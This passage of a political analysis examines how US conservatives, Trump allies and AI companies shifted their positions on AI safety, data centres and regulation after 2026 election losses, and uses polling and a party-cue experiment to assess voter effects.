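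Three days after the election, Trump promoted Stephen Miller, who designed his mass deportation programme, to White House chief of staff in place of Susie Wiles (The White House's *President Trump Names Stephen Miller as 33rd White House Chief of Staff* (2026)). Democrats and a few Republicans condemned the choice, including Representative Marlin Stutzman of Indiana, a Republican, who called it a "horrible decision" in Ynetnews' *Trump’s post-election appointment sparks uproar*. Bannon welcomed the promotion, calling Miller a MAGA warrior and saying Trump was refusing to give in to the Republican establishment, according to Head Topics' *Trump Appoints Stephen Miller as White House Chief of Staff*.

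Bannon's praise, as reported there, had nothing to do with AI, but Miller's appointment could still affect his position. Trump had said that the Super Intelligence Force would report to him and to his chief of staff, so if that arrangement stands, its leaders now answer to Miller as well as Trump. Bannon wants AI companies to expel their Chinese employees and the government to regulate the laboratories. Miller has spent his career on immigration, so he would find the first demand much easier to grant. If he granted only that one, Bannon could claim a victory, but American laboratories would lose researchers and otherwise go on as before.

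### Who held and who moved

Bannon had already split with Trump on AI in December 2025, when he opposed the president's order against state AI laws, as Hindustan Times' *The Political Skirmish Over Trump’s AI Order Is Just the Beginning* reported. He held his position when Trump attacked the warnings themselves. His view of the accord is less clear, because he gave his fullest account of what he wants in the NPR interview, two weeks before it. He is unlikely to accept promises from the executives who signed it, since he holds them in contempt, but he might accept a stronger version that Miller enforced.

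Humans First also kept opposing the companies. In mid-September Kremer told a protest in a solidly Republican West Virginia county, "I'm not a sheep, I don't just blindly follow". Her group's bus tour covered more than 8,000 miles across the country in five weeks, made over 35 stops and ended in San Francisco. Al Bayan reported that the bus stopped at the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia.

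The demands on the tour were mainly about data centres. The group's 13-point charter calls for local control over where companies put them and rejects their use for unconstitutional surveillance. Kylie Jane Kremer, a senior adviser, said the campaign wasn't against AI itself and wanted the towns that host data centres to benefit. A company could meet much of this by choosing sites more carefully and paying its neighbours better.

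In mid-October, about two weeks after the accord, Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" that proposed export controls and visa restrictions (Gold 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Gold still describes the group as wanting stronger guardrails, so it may not have dropped the compulsory testing it asked for in May. But these two proposals were aimed at China and foreigners. That makes them easier for Trump supporters to accept, but less useful against an American company that loses control of its own system.

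One likely reason is pressure from the group's own side. In July, *The hidden left-wing network powering a 'conservative' rebellion* (Schmad, 2026) reported on Fox News that Humans First had enlisted Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists for its protests while calling itself conservative. A platform with "America First" in its title gives the group a good answer to that charge.

On 11 November Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium on data centres (Merino, 2026, *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*). It was one of five priorities he proposed for his party's last six weeks in control of the Senate. The others included stripping Planned Parenthood of its funding and suspending the petrol tax. According to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026),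 the call fitted his earlier positions but was a reaction to the election losses.

Hawley's spokesperson said the moratorium on new data centres would last until Congress passed a "bill of rights" guaranteeing taxpayers no rate increases. In March Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to pause new data centres while legislators worked on regulating AI. For the moment Hawley and Sanders could vote for the same moratorium. Researchers who fear superintelligence would also gain from it, since companies need the buildings to train larger systems, though some would build abroad. But Congress could satisfy Hawley with a law on electricity prices that had nothing to do with AI, and Sanders would then need another vote to replace Hawley's.

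That law would have to be stronger than the one Senate Republicans were already advancing. Their Ratepayer Protection Act is meant to make large data centres pay for their own electricity. According to American Journal News, critics object that it only requires state commissions to hold hearings and consider standards, which they need not adopt. Hawley could reject it on his own terms because it guarantees nothing. His condition for stopping is precise enough that his allies can at least easily check whether it has been met.

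Other Republicans had backed moratoriums before the vote, including some at state level and Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, who lost. His defeat is one case in a bad year for his party, but it gives nervous Republicans little reason to think that backing a moratorium late will save them. After the election Janet Kelly, a Virginia Republican who leads the Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that favours regulation, told the Financial Times that voters expected very fast action on AI.

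None of these people adopted Trump's view that the danger is a hoax, which counts against the prediction for activists and politicians. Their demands did shift, though, towards data centres, electricity bills, chips and visas. Those demands are popular and some would slow the companies down, but a government could meet most of them without deciding anything about superintelligence.

The alliance will need such Republicans even though Democrats won. With 56 seats in the Senate, Democrats would need four more votes to end a filibuster and, if everybody voted, 11 more to override a veto. Some Democrats want to start with the researchers' demand. Yassamin Ansari, a congresswoman from Arizona, said after her re-election that halting advanced AI development and banning superintelligence should be at the top of the party's agenda from the first day. The party's leaders may not agree, and a Republican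 who likes the policy may hesitate to support it once it becomes a Democratic priority.

The companies adjusted to the Republican losses faster than their critics did. Two weeks after the election, Musk said "I'm not MAGA" and that he felt "pretty foolish" about spending so much money. Trump replied that Musk was a friend with very good intentions, according to Business Standard's *Musk distances from MAGA after Republican losses; Trump calls him a friend*. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, had called his company "anti-woke" but now described its products as "essentially progressive". Palantir and Meta hired lobbyists with closer ties to Democrats, and OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer, whose father Chuck leads the Senate Democrats.

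This may revive an old reason for distrust on the right. The far-right influencer Laura Loomer predicted that the technology companies would go back to supporting the left and reminded her followers that Meta had once banned Trump from its platforms. On the left, some Democrats who attacked the companies as Trump's backers may object to them less if the companies support Democrats instead. The industry already has allies in the party. Leading the Future, the pro-AI political fund, spent over $300,000 in the primaries on Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who kept his seat.

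### What a cue from Trump should do to voters

The prediction about Trump was mainly about voters, who behave differently from activists. The best evidence on how voters respond to him comes from an experiment by the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope, published in 2019 as *Does Party Trump Ideology?* Because Trump had at various times taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, they could truthfully tell some respondents that he supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. They asked a third group about the policies without mentioning him. If Republicans judged policies by conservative principle, hearing that Trump supported a liberal policy should not have changed their views.

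Many of them did follow Trump. Those most likely to follow him in either direction were people who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, people who approved of him and people who called themselves conservative. Barber and Pope concluded that group loyalty motivated many Americans more than ideological principle did.

On this evidence, Trump's dismissal of AI risk should move Republicans towards his position, especially those who follow the subject least. Kremer, Bannon and Hawley have thought about AI for years or campaigned on it full time, so they would be expected to move least. Their firmness therefore doesn't show whether their audiences are drifting away.

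The experiment may overstate how much Trump's position affected voters outside it. Respondents answered straight after learning it, with nobody to contradict him. In the autumn of 2026 Republicans also heard from Hawley, Bannon, Pope Leo and many campaign advertisements, and Trump moved from the hoax to the accord within weeks. But voters may be easier to sway on AI than on taxes or abortion, because most have only recently begun to think about it.

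A survey polled 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, just after Trump first rejected a slowdown. The one-page summary, *Trump and AI* (2026), doesn't name a sponsor, so its figures deserve less weight than those of an established pollster. Among Republicans, 73 per cent put safety ahead of innovation in AI and 18 per cent put innovation first. Yet only 18 per cent of Republicans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI policy, while 40 per cent approved and 42 per cent weren't sure. At least 55 per cent of Republicans must therefore have put safety first without disapproving of his handling of AI policy.

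These are the voters the alliance has to worry about. Some of them may already have thought Trump was on their side, since 28 per cent of Republicans said that he put safety before innovation. The 42 per cent who were unsure offer a way to test Barber and Pope's theory. In the same survey 77 per cent of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, so if voters take their cue from him, many of the unsure should come to approve of his AI policy too. More of them should come to disapprove if their concern about safety is stronger than their loyalty to him.

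The Associated Press and NORC conducted the larger poll, interviewing 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. They found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the speed was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. The share who said "too fast" was 76 per cent among Democrats and 54 per cent among Republicans. Sixty-seven per cent of all adults disapproved of Trump's performance on AI. The poll ended the day before the companies signed the accord, so it can't show whether their promises reassured anybody.

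The 22-point gap between the parties does not show that Republicans followed Trump. Showing that would require asking Republicans the same question before and after his remarks, and the Los Angeles Times' report of the poll gives no earlier result. FLI's February poll had already found a gap between Kamala Harris's voters and Trump's, although on a very different question. Democrats alone could also have widened the gap, if they became more worried because Trump said there was nothing to worry about.

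Republicans also have their own reasons to be less concerned about speed. They were more likely than Democrats to rate economic growth as highly important. Without mentioning Trump, Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican from Albuquerque, told the pollsters' reporters that AI could make people lazy and cause them to lose personal connections, but that its pace didn't bother her because technology always speeds up once it starts.

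Even a repeat of the poll would not reliably detect a modest effect. If 40 per cent of the sample were Republicans, that would be about 856 people. For a simple random sample of that size, a result of 54 per cent has a margin of error of about 3.3 points, and the change between two such polls has a margin of about 4.7. Weighting would make both margins larger. If Trump persuaded one in twelve of the Republicans who thought AI was moving too fast, the figure would fall by 4.5 points, which is within the margin of error for the change.
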